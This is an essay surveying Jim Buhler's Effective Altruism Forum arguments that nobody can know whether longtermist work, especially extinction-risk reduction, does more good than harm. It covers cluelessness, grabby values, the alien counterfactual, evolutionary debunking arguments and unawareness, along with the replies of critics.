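# Jim Buhler on whether we can know that longtermist work does more good than harm

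## Background: cluelessness, and why the value of human survival is disputed

Cluelessness, in moral philosophy, means not knowing whether an action will do more good than harm when all its consequences are counted, including those thousands or millions of years away. Jim Buhler writes about it mainly on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Buhler's first series there, *What values will control the Future?* (2023), was about the values that powerful civilisations are likely to hold. A later series, *On Cluelessness*, is about whether anyone can tell if an attempt to improve the distant future makes it better or worse. By 2026 Buhler was also on the team running the Cross-Cause Fund, through which Rethink Priorities (2026), a research organisation, divides donors' money between global health, animal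 welfare and global catastrophic risks.

### Longtermism and the premise at issue

Buhler questions longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are especially important morally. The philosopher William MacAskill defines it as the view that making the distant future go better is one of the main moral tasks facing people today. Bramble (2023) remarks in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism* that this sounds modest, since hardly anyone objects to guarding against nuclear war or asteroids, but becomes radical once one sees what longtermists mean by the long term.

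The argument behind it is about scale. Countless generations may come after ours, so an action that affects them as well as us will, in expectation, affect far more of them. Extinction would remove all those generations at once, and so longtermists have given much of their attention to extinction-risk reduction, meaning work that lowers the chance that humanity dies out. A short formula brings out what this reasoning needs. Let Δp be the amount by which a project lowers the probability of extinction, S the total value of the future if humanity survives, and R the total value of whatever happens if it does not. The project is then worth

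Δp × (S − R).

A vast future makes the bracket large in magnitude, but it may still be negative. If S is smaller than R, a project does more harm the more it lowers the risk.

Buhler points out this gap in a comment on a post that urged animal advocates to concentrate on the far future. Buhler argues that the longtermist case rests on two hidden assumptions. The first is that we can make a difference to all these future beings. We may not be able to, because the events that would permanently fix the course of history may be very unlikely, or may happen whatever we do. The second is that we can tell whether our influence helps or harms them. Buhler grants that there are plausible arguments for both assumptions but thinks the second needs more defence. In the formula, the second assumption concerns the sign of the bracket, that is, whether the total expected effect is positive or negative.

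### Simple and complex cluelessness

A natural reply is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out and we can judge actions by the effects we can foresee. The philosopher Hilary Greaves concluded in "Cluelessness" (2016) that this reply works for one kind of ignorance but not for another.

It holds in cases like the following. Moving my hand to the left might disturb the air in a way that eventually sets off a hurricane in Bangladesh, which makes many people homeless, which sparks an uprising, which leads to democratic reform. Keeping my hand still might do exactly the same, and I have no evidence that either story is more likely. According to the principle of indifference, someone with no relevant evidence should divide their confidence equally among the possible outcomes. If I give each choice a one-in-a-billion chance of starting the hurricane, the hurricane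 and its aftermath add the same amount to the expected value of both, whatever they are worth, so they don't affect the comparison. One choice may in fact turn out enormously better than the other, but this gives me no reason to prefer either. Greaves calls this situation simple cluelessness.

Greaves's example of the other sort is population. Some arguments suggest that the world has too many people and others that it has too few, and the long-run value of an action that saves or prevents many lives depends on which arguments are right. The principle of indifference does not apply here, because it requires relevant evidence to be missing, whereas the worry about strained resources and the hope that more people will produce more ideas each have their own evidence. Greaves adds that no plausible principle requires us to assign a probability of 50% whenever the arguments on a question are inconclusive.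 She defines complex cluelessness as a situation in which we have some reason to think that the unforeseen consequences of one action would tend to be substantially better than those of another, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

One way to describe the state of mind of someone in this position is as an imprecise credence, a degree of belief expressed as a range of probabilities. A credence of 30% to 70%, for example, is different from a credence of 50%. Someone who bets repeatedly on a fair coin can expect to win half the time and can work out what the bets are worth, but someone with a credence of 30% to 70% has no such expectation.

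Greaves came back to the problem in a 2020 talk, "Evidence, cluelessness, and the long term", with charity as the main example. An evaluator such as GiveWell can estimate how many deaths a programme of malaria nets prevents, and has tried to allow for some indirect effects in the medium term. The effects on population and economic life over the following centuries are probably larger, and nobody has measured them. Greaves considered five responses:

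- make the analysis more sophisticated, which brings in some further effects and leaves the more distant ones where they were;
- give up the attempt to do the most good;
- make bold guesses about whatever nobody can measure;
- ignore what nobody can estimate, although it may well outweigh the rest;
- "go longtermist", and look for actions whose effects on the far future are themselves predictable enough to guide us, with extinction-risk reduction as the leading candidate.

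Greaves was most sympathetic to the longtermist response. Buhler (2025) is not persuaded. *A list of resources on Cluelessness* includes the 2016 paper's treatment of complex cluelessness among the reasons for being clueless, but puts the talk, from its twenty-sixth minute on, among works that in Buhler's opinion "simply claim we know things". Greaves's later defence of longtermism with MacAskill is listed elsewhere, as a real attempt at an answer. Greaves and Buhler disagree about whether promoting human survival avoids the problem that malaria nets face. It does only if we have good grounds for thinking that S is greater than R.

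### Which values would spread

Even if nothing would replace us, so that R is zero, people disagree about S. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) doubts that human values will shape how Earth's descendants settle space, and expects that even if they do, settlement is more likely to increase total suffering than reduce it. This matters most to people with suffering-focused views, which give priority to preventing suffering, especially intense suffering, and which Vinding (2020) defends in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*. *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* argues instead that people are mostly lazy and seldom evil, so they will cause suffering only where it saves them effort. It adds that the most efficient solutions do not seem to involve suffering, so technology should lead away from it.

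Both sides here are guessing at what future people will want and do. Buhler's 2023 posts approach that question through competition. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) develops an idea that the economist Robin Hanson put forward in 1998, and takes the word "grabby" from discussions of civilisations that expand and seize territory. Buhler argues that almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gather resources and spread to new places, but that some values push harder in that direction than others. Agents who prize expansion for its own sake, for example, will colonise more, or faster, than agents who dislike polluting space. Over time the keener expanders will control more territory and resources, so we should expect expansion-friendly values to be over-represented among the most powerful civilisations, all else being equal.

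This selection could work at two levels. Within a civilisation, the factions best adapted to expansion gradually come to control most of it. Between civilisations, the grabbier ones end up with more of the universe. Buhler expects selection within a civilisation to matter far more, because there is much more room for it. The exception is if a civilisation's values become permanent before this selection has had time to operate, which would leave only selection between civilisations.

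It is unclear how strong the effect would be. Buhler thinks that advanced AI might speed up selection within a civilisation, and borrows Hanson's suggestion that many humans now live in a "Dream Time", an unusual period in which people are free to value almost anything. But the effect would be weaker if agents of every kind settled space first, so as not to fall behind, and pursued their real aims afterwards. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that agents who want to fill the universe with rich and happy lives would be nearly as expansionist as agents who want only to expand. One reader of the post observed that the people now competing to control AI seem only somewhat grabbier than average. Another pointed out that if travel close to the speed of light takes few resources, a slightly grabby civilisation will spread about as fast as an extremely grabby one. Buhler calls the thesis trivially true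 and its significance quite uncertain, which seems right, since the thesis depends mostly on the condition "all else being equal".

In *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* (July 2023), Buhler applies the thesis to concern about suffering. Suppose two groups are competing for the same region of space. One has humane values, so it wants pleasure to exist and suffering not to. The other, the "positive utilitarians", wants pleasure and considers nothing bad. If the humane group expanded as fast as it could, it would expect to cause x units of suffering for every 10 units of value it created. Buhler calls the ratio x/10 the group's disvalue penalty. The positive utilitarians have a penalty of zero, so they can set off at once, while the humane group spends time and resources working out how to avoid causing suffering, and perhaps whether to expand at all. Buhler calls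 the humane group's resulting disadvantage the Upside-focused Colonist Curse.

Buhler argues that the humane group cannot expand now and worry about suffering later, because some precautions cannot wait. It has to think about how to avoid disastrous conflicts before it meets its rivals, and before running huge numbers of the computer programs it uses for expansion, it has to think about whether they can suffer. It also has to protect its values early against drift and sabotage, because it has more to lose than a group that does not mind suffering. Joining the positive utilitarians and arguing for caution from inside would not help much either, since the members who pressed hardest for caution would slow the project down and gradually lose their place in it.

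The claim is that low concern for suffering is more likely than it would otherwise be in the largest futures, those in which someone colonises a great deal of space. It is not a forecast that our descendants will be callous. Other forces may prove stronger, and Buhler ends the post "deeply uncertain" about how much the curse matters. A commenter, dotsam, offered a reason from the physicist David Deutsch to expect the reverse: long-term success depends on the growth of knowledge, which depends on tolerance and openness to criticism, and a society with those habits would correct its moral errors as well as its scientific ones.

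### The alien counterfactual

The same selection would act on everyone else who expands, which is how the posts bear on R. Earth has hundreds of millions of years left in which another intelligent species might evolve, and extraterrestrials might one day reach our part of the universe. The alien counterfactual is the future in which one of these civilisations takes the place humanity would have had. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that colonisation by others would probably be worse than colonisation by our descendants, because our considered preferences probably overlap more with those of other humans. They counted this in favour of reducing extinction risk.

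Buhler answered in 2023 that in the largest futures, competition would push human and alien expanders towards similar values, so it might not matter much which of them won. Buhler added several qualifications. If many alien civilisations are not sentient, humans are more likely to spread things like pleasure. If the future is good on balance, it is better to have it sooner than to wait for aliens to arrive. And a hostile artificial intelligence could destroy humanity and also prevent any later civilisation from replacing it.

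The commenter CMD objected that similar pressures do not reliably produce similar results, because biological and cultural evolution have produced very diverse creatures and societies. Charlie Guthmann replied that the argument requires only equal averages, and gave an example with three contenders whose victories would be worth 1, 2 and 3. If humanity is the contender worth 2, and the other two are equally likely to win in its absence, the expected value is 2 with or without humanity, even though no two contenders share the same values. CMD accepted the correction. It answers the objection to the argument's logic, but it does not establish that humanity is average or resolve CMD's doubt about the strength of the selection.

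Up to this point, Buhler argued that S and R may be close together, which would make reducing extinction risk less important than longtermists suppose. In *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, its importance instead depends on whether one prefers the aliens' degree of concern for suffering or that of the AI systems humanity would build. By November 2024, in comments under *The ‘Dog vs Cat’ cluelessness dilemma (and whether it makes sense)*, Buhler treated selection against concern for suffering as one consideration among many, some of which nobody may ever think of, and declined to say whether a replacement would do better or worse than we would. We can't avoid affecting the outcome, because, as Buhler notes in another comment, anything that lowers the risk of extinction makes the alien counterfactual less likely and a meeting between our civilisation and an alien one more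 likely.

Buhler insists that this agnosticism is not a 50% credence that the aliens would do better. An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose survival is worth +100 if our future is better than the replacement's and −100 if it is worse. If p is the probability that ours is better, the expected value of survival is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. Now suppose there is also a small extra reason for survival, worth +5.

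| Credence that our future is the better one | Expected value of survival | With the extra reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 0 | +5 |
| Anywhere from 30% to 70% | −40 to +40 | −35 to +45 |

The extra reason settles the matter for a person with the precise credence, who had found the two outcomes exactly balanced, but not for a person with the imprecise credence. Only a reason worth more than +40 would lift that person's whole range above zero. Buhler takes the name for this pattern, "insensitivity to mild sweetening", from a 2012 paper by the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield. Similarly, someone torn between two careers does not usually decide because one turns out to pay slightly more, which suggests that they never thought the two exactly equal. A new argument for reducing extinction risk, even a sound one, may therefore not resolve a person's cluelessness.

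Not everyone accepts that a range of this kind should stop us from acting. In the same discussion, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt treated imprecise credences as a sign of unfinished thinking. With more effort the range would narrow, and in the meantime we can guess where it would end up. Suppose a bet pays $2 if the twentieth digit of pi is even and costs $1 if it is odd. Before looking up the digit, one might say that the probability of its being even lies anywhere from 0 to 1. The bet is still obviously a good one, with an expected gain of about 50 cents. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written extensively on cluelessness, answered that if an action's expected value is positive in some parts of the range and negative in others, the standard theory of such credences does not yet give us a reason to take it. Cotton-Barratt seems to be right about the bet. But the digits of pi resemble the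 hurricane more than the population question, because nothing we know favours odd over even, and the guess of 50% comes from that symmetry. Humanity and its possible replacements differ in many ways that might matter, with arguments on each side, so a best guess about them would need a different basis.

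## November 2024 to March 2025: a thought experiment and two evolutionary arguments

### Dogs or cats

Buhler's series *On Cluelessness* opens with a thought experiment in which a billionaire who loves companion animals wants to give almost all his wealth to animal shelters. He asks an adviser, who is unusually good at forecasting the effects of donations, whether to choose dog shelters or cat shelters. He can't split the money, and he wants whatever is best for all beings and for all time. A gift that large would change how people feel about dogs and cats, how they live and what they buy. These changes would affect economic growth, technology, the size of human and animal populations, and the likelihood of a third world war. The adviser can foresee some of this, but has no idea which gift would be better, or whether either would be better than no gift at all.

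Philosophers already had examples of this kind. Greaves wrote about helping an old lady across the street, and Andreas Mogensen (2021) compared the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children. Buhler objected that people come to both cases feeling that one option is obviously better, which biases them. Hardly anyone has that feeling about dog and cat shelters. Buhler also hoped that the size of the gift would rule out an old reply to cluelessness, that an action's effects die away like ripples in a pond.

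Isaac Dunn, a commenter, agreed that we are clueless about the overall consequences of our actions but thought it quite possible that the choice would make no difference to the far future. Another commenter, OscarD, thought the two gifts might well have roughly the same long-term effects in expectation. That would make this a case of simple cluelessness, like the hurricane, unless Buhler could say why one gift would predictably change growth or values more than the other. OscarD suggested comparing vaccine research with clean energy research. A tuberculosis vaccine might save more lives, which would raise population and growth and make climate change slightly worse, whereas clean energy would slightly reduce climate change and raise population after a longer delay.

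Buhler admitted that the shelters were not obviously a case of complex cluelessness. He liked the alternative but worried that most longtermists would already have an opinion on vaccines and energy. OscarD's criticism seems right, because Greaves's definition requires systematic reasons on both sides and the effects in the story are mostly chaotic.

### Whether unknown effects cancel out

Buhler and OscarD then discussed what to assume about effects that nobody has thought of. Buhler was agnostic about the shelters mainly because he thought we will always have missed, or be unable to understand, some crucial considerations that could reverse the verdict. OscarD proposed giving some probability, maybe more than 10%, to the possibility that we have already found all the considerations as big as "consider nonhumans" or "consider future generations", and basing the decision on that possibility.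 Buhler replied that this means either assuming that the unknown effects cancel out in all the other cases or no longer caring about the overall result. OscarD was inclined to accept that they cancel out.

Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that unknown effects tend to point the same way as the known ones rather than cancel out. If the considerations we know of were a random sample of all those bearing on an action, and most of them counted against it, that would be evidence that most of the others do too. Our discoveries are not random, but he saw no reason to expect them to mislead us on average. He added that the pattern seems to hold in easier cases, such as whether effective altruists should steal in order to give, where a newly discovered consideration is more likely to count against stealing than for it. For dogs and cats, he thought the correlation would be tiny, and following the known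 considerations would turn out wrong nearly half the time. He guessed that switching the billions to the better kind of shelter would be worth more than a cent but less than $100.

Tomasik (2013) had reasoned similarly in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*. In one example, a boy called Andrew sees people being stuck with needles at a blood drive and decides not to take part, a judgment Tomasik scores as −1. Andrew later learns that donated blood saves lives, which scores +3, so the total becomes +2 and he gives blood. More discoveries follow, and some reverse his conclusion again. Tomasik proposes that Andrew can estimate the effect of future discoveries from how past ones changed his mind. Another example is starting fights with strangers on the street. Almost every consideration we can think of counts against it, which suggests to Tomasik that most of the undiscovered ones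 do too.

Buhler had already objected to part of this essay in notes written in August 2024. Tomasik recommends causes that do well across a wide range of scenarios, such as promoting cooperation and philosophical reflection. Buhler (2025), in *A summary of Tomasik’s Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, replies that doing well in the scenarios we have thought of is very different from doing well in those we haven't. He adds that an undiscovered consideration could also overturn our view of which causes are robust.

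Buhler (2025) replied more fully in March with *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, which argues that the considerations we find and can estimate are almost certainly a biased sample, and that we don't know the direction of the bias. Our dislike of street fights may make us quicker to notice reasons why they are bad for the world, or tribal instincts may make us quicker to notice reasons why they are good. We can't assume that these possibilities balance, because this is another case of complex cluelessness. Buhler does not conclude that street fights are fine. The ordinary objection to them has nothing to do with their total effects until the end of time, so it can't be used as evidence about those effects.

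A formula makes the dispute easier to see. Let K be the net value of the considerations we know about, and suppose that the unknown ones add r times as much, on average. The total is then

K × (1 + r).

If unknown effects cancel out, r is 0. Cotton-Barratt thinks r is slightly above 0. In either case the total has the same sign as K, so we can act on what we know. Buhler thinks we can't say what r is. But a negative r is not enough to change the total's sign. If r were −0.5, our sample would be misleading about the unknown considerations, but K would still have the right sign. The sign changes only if r is below −1, so Buhler needs the unknown considerations to be at least as weighty as the known ones and possibly opposed to them. That is easy to believe about a choice whose effects last for millions of years, but the March post argues only about the direction of the bias, not its strength.

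Cotton-Barratt conceded to Anthony DiGiovanni that undiscovered arguments about unknown considerations might outweigh his own argument, so we should be wary of relying too heavily on it. Buhler went to read more, and the thread ends with his March 2025 comment linking to the new post.

### The argument from evolution

Most of the March post is about a different question. If our beliefs about the far future rest on intuition, is there any reason to think that the intuition is reliable? Buhler's argument has two premises:

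- **P1.** Anyone's beliefs about which actions improve the long-term future depend decisively on judgment calls, which are intuitions that the available evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines.
- **P2.** Evolution has never worked, even indirectly, against people who get these particular judgment calls wrong.

Buhler concludes that agnosticism is the only warranted view about which actions longtermism recommends. Buhler describes the post as quick initial reflections meant to draw out objections.

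In support of P1, Buhler lists what someone would have to consider before deciding whether extinction-risk reduction is good:

- what is valuable, and which goods can make up for which harms;
- which animals matter morally, and how much;
- whether and when humanity will stop farming animals whose lives are miserable;
- how well wild animals fare, and whether we will spread them to other planets;
- whether digital minds could be sentient, and how their development would go;
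- whether humanity will colonise space, how much of it, and who will do so;
- how many parties will share control of transformative AI, and what they will value;
- how likely it is that conflict or malevolent people will cause astronomical suffering;
- whether and when another civilisation would take our place;
- what civilisations would lose by fighting each other and gain by trading;
- how all of these interact, what to make of the considerations nobody has thought of, and how to weigh everything together.

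In the terms used earlier, most of these affect S, the value of the future if humanity survives, and a few affect R, the value of what happens otherwise. Buhler claims that two equally able people with the same evidence about them could reach different verdicts without either making a mistake that the other could point out. Buhler does not claim that nobody can have such evidence. Buhler also thinks that preserving option value, so that better-informed descendants can decide, doesn't avoid the problem, because the argument for doing so also requires judgment calls.

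Buhler expected more resistance to P2. One objection is that people who know how to influence the far future will have more lasting influence, so selection should favour them. Buhler agrees that they will have more influence but says this gives no reason to expect it to be good. Another objection is that good judgment about the far future might be a by-product of abilities that did help our ancestors. Buhler calls this a lucky coincidence that someone would need to explain. Longtermists might also ask where their intuitions came from, if not from a process that tracks the truth. Buhler answers that we don't need to know. For example, we can doubt that evolution selected for accurate pictures of aliens without knowing why people have long pictured them as small and green.

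Another objection is that P2 defeats itself, because assessing it also takes judgment calls. Buhler replies that it takes only basic logic and an understanding of what the theory of evolution implies. Ancestors who couldn't reason at a basic level died, whereas nobody died from being wrong about the effects of their actions on the far future. This answers the objection, but it leaves P2 less secure than Buhler suggests. How far an ability that evolved for one purpose carries over to another is an empirical question that logic alone can't settle. Our ancestors didn't need to understand quantum mechanics either, but physicists can use experiments to find errors in their reasoning, and we have no comparable way to check whether we have improved the next million years.

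Michael St. Jules, another commenter, pointed out that the conclusion does not follow from P1 and P2 alone. The argument also assumes that only evolution could have made our judgment calls reliable, and that a belief needs a reliable source to be warranted. Buhler accepted both points and added a note to the post the same day. The first assumption is a less serious problem than the second. Training can make people's hunches reliable, as when a doctor learns from which patients recover, but it needs feedback that the far future doesn't give. The second assumption conflicts with phenomenal conservatism, the view that something seeming true can by itself give us some justification for believing it. Buhler was assuming that this view is false, at least here, so a longtermist who accepts phenomenal conservatism can reject the argument without disputing P1 or P2.

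OscarD found P2 solid but questioned P1. OscarD suggested that some actions may be slightly more likely to be good than bad whatever the future should look like, such as getting the most altruistic person you know to think about moral philosophy, or making a powerful person more altruistic. Buhler asked OscarD to imagine Alice, who is equally able and informed and agrees about all the relevant factors, but thinks that teaching altruists about longtermism is slightly bad. Buhler then asked what could explain the disagreement except different judgment calls.

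OscarD compared this with the 2024 American presidential election. Well-informed people disagreed about the odds, but nobody thinks they should all have said 50%. Buhler agreed that P1 is true of elections but said that P2 isn't, because some forecasters have proved good at predicting them. Presumably they can do this because sensing where society was heading helped our ancestors survive. But if OscarD's credence that the outreach is good is 53% and Alice's is 45%, Buhler sees no reason to trust either number more than a random guess.

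OscarD gave the final reply on 18 March 2025. Given those numbers, OscarD has a reason to do the outreach and Alice has a reason to stop it, so neither is paralysed. They are clueless only if both should suspend judgment instead, which OscarD thought depended on whether we should always have precise credences. OscarD also doubted that there is a clear line between judgment calls and weak evidence.

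The disagreement is only partly about precision. If I learned that my 53% had come from a dart, I would stop using it whether or not I thought credences should be precise. The dispute about precision affects only whether I should go back to exactly 50% or to a wide range.

### Optimism and having children

Three weeks after the first post, Buhler (2025) made a narrower argument in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, against the view that we can and should improve the far future by preventing extinction and helping humanity towards a bigger future (optimistic longtermism). The earlier argument was that evolution did nothing to make our judgment calls accurate. The new one is that evolution may have pushed them towards a particular answer. People who felt hopeful about humanity's future may have had more children and passed the hopefulness on, whether or not it was justified.

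Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. Such an argument is meant to undermine a belief by explaining why people hold it in a way that has nothing to do with whether it's true. Explaining where a belief came from doesn't normally refute it, since there may be good arguments for it anyway. Buhler answers that the available arguments about extinction risk don't settle the matter. If a judgment call decides which side someone takes, the important question is whether that judgment is reliable.

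Buhler claims less here than in the earlier post, and calls the argument "valid -- although not necessarily strong". Its strength depends on whether pressure towards having children explains longtermists' optimism better than an ability to judge the far future correctly. The argument gives a reason to doubt that survival is good, but it doesn't support the pessimistic view that survival is bad. Buhler targeted optimism because it is more popular than pessimism.

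Cody Fenwick, a commenter, objected that nobody has shown that any such selection happened. Evolution could have led people to have plenty of children by making them want sex and care for their young, without giving them opinions about population ethics. Many people also feel that creating a happy person is morally neutral, which would be surprising if evolution had made us favour larger populations. Buhler replied that it was trivially true that some selection for optimism exists, and that only its strength was in doubt. Fenwick disagreed because selection requires the trait to be heritable, which Buhler had not shown. He added that one can invent an evolutionary story for almost any belief, including pessimism, which alerts people to dangers.

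Buhler thought the views of people who don't care about the far future were irrelevant. He wanted to explain why most people who do care think human survival is good, when they could think it bad or have no opinion. He argued that believing humanity should be saved and enlarged favours reproduction more than the opposite belief does. Fenwick called the comparison absurd, saying there was no reason to think that longtermist beliefs were heritable or selected for at all. On 27 March Buhler asked whether evolution could influence such beliefs only if it had selected for concern about the far future itself, and Fenwick did not reply.

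Fenwick is right that Buhler gave no evidence of selection for optimism, and such selection can't be taken for granted. But the objection supports the earlier argument, because if evolution did not shape beliefs about the far future at all, it did not shape them to be correct.

### Chappell's objection

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected to the whole approach. He argued that if a belief can't be justified when it rests on a judgment call, then we can't justify believing that the external world exists, because no argument will force a determined sceptic to agree. He thought it was good sense to believe that everyone dying would be bad, and that it would take much more than a debunking argument to overturn this belief.

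Buhler replied that judgment calls may well be justified, but that we should ask whether they are reliable. Buhler also thought it unfair to ask whether it would be bad "for everyone to die", since that appeals to feelings that have little to do with the far future. The commenter JoA similarly argued that if extinction is exceptionally bad because no future people will exist, being agnostic about it is less strange than Chappell's wording suggests. Chappell agreed that the absence of future people was a very important part of what he meant, but insisted that someone can be very uncertain how the future will go and still be confident that survival is good in expectation.

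Buhler then asked whether a belief would be discredited if, like that of an imaginary Alice who favours having children, it was held only because it helped the believer's ancestors to reproduce. Chappell said it wouldn't. Philosophical truths don't cause anything, so every philosophical belief has a causal explanation that leaves out its truth, and if that discredited Alice's belief it would discredit them all. Chappell added that evolution also disposes us to think that pain is bad, which is true. Chappell applied the same reasoning to Derek Parfit's example of a hypnotist who tosses a coin to decide which moral belief to implant in someone. Parfit thought that discovering this should make the person doubt the belief, but Chappell thinks that the person should have been examining it all along, and that learning about the hypnotist adds no further reason for doubt. In Chappell's view, we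 should look directly at the reasons for and against a belief, and debunking arguments are "a sideshow".

This is more convincing about values than about facts. If I learned that a hypnotist had chosen my belief about when the last train leaves, I would check the timetable. Many items on Buhler's list are also factual, such as whether another civilisation would replace us and whether humanity will keep farming animals. Chappell's claim that philosophical truths have no effects doesn't justify trusting our guesses about these questions.

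Finally, Buhler asked what two people who had considered every argument and still disagreed would have left to discuss, apart from whose judgment calls track the truth. Chappell answered that there would probably be nothing, because there is no neutral way to tell whose starting points are better. Each person may reasonably keep their own, and whoever is right will have been partly lucky. On 1 April 2025 Buhler thanked Chappell and was glad they had found the crux. Buhler wants a reason to trust a judgment that doesn't depend on the judgment itself, and Chappell thinks nobody can meet that demand for their most basic beliefs.

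Chappell returned to the subject in August 2026, during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (Chappell, 2026) proposes a principle close to Cotton-Barratt's, that actions which look good in the short run are more likely than not to be good in the long run. Chappell treats this as common sense and uses nuclear war as a test, since surely we should expect it to be bad. One commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard" who has considered the same arguments and concludes that nuclear war would be good, because the survivors might be more peaceful or better aliens might replace us. The commenter asked why we should trust Richard over Anti-Richard. Chappell replied that one could ask the same about someone who expects the future not to resemble the past, and that we can only look at the claims and judge which is more credible.

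The commenter answered with P2. Hardly anyone denies that jumping off a cliff is likely to be fatal, because the people who would have denied it died from jumping. No such process has removed people with mistaken views about nuclear war's effects over millions of years. This argument would not satisfy a sceptic who doubts the evidence for evolution, but it lets someone who accepts that evidence trust everyday judgments while doubting those about the far future.

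## October 2025: the outcomes we have not thought of

The March 2025 arguments were mostly about considerations that people can list, such as the welfare of wild animals or the chance that another civilisation would replace us. Buhler added in passing that some relevant considerations had probably not occurred to anyone, which made the problem worse. In October 2025 Buhler made this the main point of a long essay, which argued that discussions of longtermism should focus on unawareness, our inability to list or grasp some of the possible outcomes of an action.

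Buhler thought the other disputes about longtermism, such as whether to discount the interests of future people or to act on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, were nearly over. Our unawareness of some possible outcomes also strengthens the case against people like OscarD and Chappell, who think we may weigh the considerations we know about and act on the result. Buhler suggests that even if this is defensible for those considerations, it doesn't tell us what to do if the decisive ones are unknown.

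Others had raised the problem before Buhler. The philosopher Joe Roussos argued in slides from 2021 that we are probably unaware of the most significant long-run effects of our actions, and David Thorstad discussed the problem on his blog in March 2025. Buhler owes most to Anthony DiGiovanni, who published a sequence of posts on unawareness in June 2025. In one of these, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we can't do ordinary expected-value calculations when we can't conceive of many of the relevant futures, and that we can't trust our intuitions to allow for the missing ones precisely enough. He proposes calculating an action's expected value under each of a set of probability distributions, and judging one action better than another only if it does better under all of them. This is the position of the person with a credence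 of 30% to 70%, except that the range now also reflects outcomes nobody has thought of.

DiGiovanni mostly examined particular strategies, such as preventing an AI takeover. Buhler asks whether preventing human extinction is good at all, and argues that doubt about this extends to almost everything else longtermists do.

### Determinative unawareness

Buhler's example is Lola, a longtermist deciding whether to donate to a campaign for large-scale solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Even if she knew all its important effects over the next hundred years, she wouldn't want to decide on that basis, because a century is a tiny part of what she cares about. Knowing its very long-run effects on the climate wouldn't be enough either. Her donation might also affect the likelihood of existential catastrophes by changing the resilience of ecosystems, the likelihood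 of wars over resources and the technologies that later societies are stuck with. Lola can name a few of these routes, but she has probably never thought of the most important ones.

Buhler calls Lola's situation determinative unawareness. Someone is in it if the available actions have possible outcomes that the person is not aware of when choosing and that would, if included, change how the options compare by any reasonable standard. The last condition is too strong if we take it literally. If Lola knew that the missing outcomes would reverse her ranking, she could reverse it herself. Her difficulty is that they could easily reverse it and she can't tell whether they would.

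Unawareness doesn't matter much in decisions with narrower aims. Someone choosing a present for an old friend or treating a headache isn't trying to produce the best total consequences, and GiveWell tries only to help particular people in the fairly near future.

As with the street fights, Lola can't assume that the unknown effects cancel out. The history of technology suggests that unforeseen harms tend to outweigh unforeseen benefits. But people tend to judge harmful actions more severely than harmful omissions, so she may have noticed reasons against acting more readily than reasons for it. This is complex cluelessness again, and according to Buhler, she wouldn't know what to do even if she were completely confident about the known effects of her donation.

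### Greaves and MacAskill's replies

Buhler's main opponents are Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They defended longtermism in a working paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021), and a later version appeared in *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). In the working paper, they imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have missed the enormous value of bringing the scientific and industrial revolutions forward and might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. Greaves and MacAskill accept that we may be making mistakes just as large, but they do not think this calls for a different way of making decisions.

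They first reply that unawareness resembles an ordinary lack of information. If we knew more about which possibility was real, we would calculate different expected values and perhaps choose differently, but this doesn't make it irrational to act on what we know now. They think the same is true if our picture of the possibilities is too coarse.

Their second reply is that we can group the possibilities we haven't thought of at all into a single "catchall" state and give it a probability and a value like any other state. We might revise those numbers if we later discovered what was in it, but until then we can reasonably act on our existing assessments.

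They also observe that we can judge the actions we have thought of, even though the best available action may be one that nobody has thought of. Buhler agrees with this and disputes only the other two replies.

Buhler thinks the first reply could mean either that unawareness is not decisive for some longtermist projects, or that we can put a value on the unknown outcomes even when unawareness is decisive. The first reading depends on finding such a project, and the second leads to the catchall.

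### What is the catchall worth?

Let p be the probability of the catchall, A the expected value of an action if one of the outcomes we have thought of comes about, and U its expected value if something else happens. The action's total expected value is

(1 − p) × A + p × U.

Suppose p is 20% and A is +10. The known outcomes then contribute +8, and the action is worth taking if U is above −40. But if we know only that U lies between −100 and +100, the total lies between −12 and +28, so we don't know its sign. Buhler objects that Greaves and MacAskill do not explain how to arrive at a figure for U. They say that unawareness can affect which probabilities and values are reasonable, and that their own estimates remain reasonable after allowing for it. But they don't show how they allowed for it, so Buhler's objection stands. They don't need an exact figure, though, since in this example a good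 reason to think that U is above −40 would be enough.

Symmetry might provide such a reason. In July 2026, Tremlett and DiGiovanni (2026) ran a question session on the EA Forum titled *AMA* ("ask me anything"), where the commenter RobertJones posted a question on behalf of the AI model Claude. Suppose an urn contains coins with every possible bias, and each coin is matched by another that is equally biased towards the other side. If we draw a coin and toss it, we should be exactly 50% confident in either side, although we know nothing about that coin's bias. Why not treat the catchall the same way? DiGiovanni answered that we can have general reasons to think the unknown possibilities are lopsided without knowing what any of them are. Buhler's two reasons in Lola's case are of this kind. RobertJones then asked whether the range of values for U should be only as wide as these general reasons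 could justify. This is a good question for Buhler too, because an argument that our sample is biased does not by itself show that U could be below −40.

Another way to estimate U is to look at how similar decisions turned out. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin proposed this in 2013. Buhler accepts that it would work if there were enough similar cases, but thinks there are hardly any for decisions about the far future.

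Longtermists have examples of lasting influence. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia. Greaves and MacAskill report that by 1990 the funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million respectively. Some long-range forecasts have also succeeded, including population projections and climate models from the 1980s. Buhler replies that nobody doubts that people can have lasting effects or predict some fairly simple trends decades ahead. Neither Franklin nor the climate modellers had to work out whether their actions would improve the whole future for every being in it.

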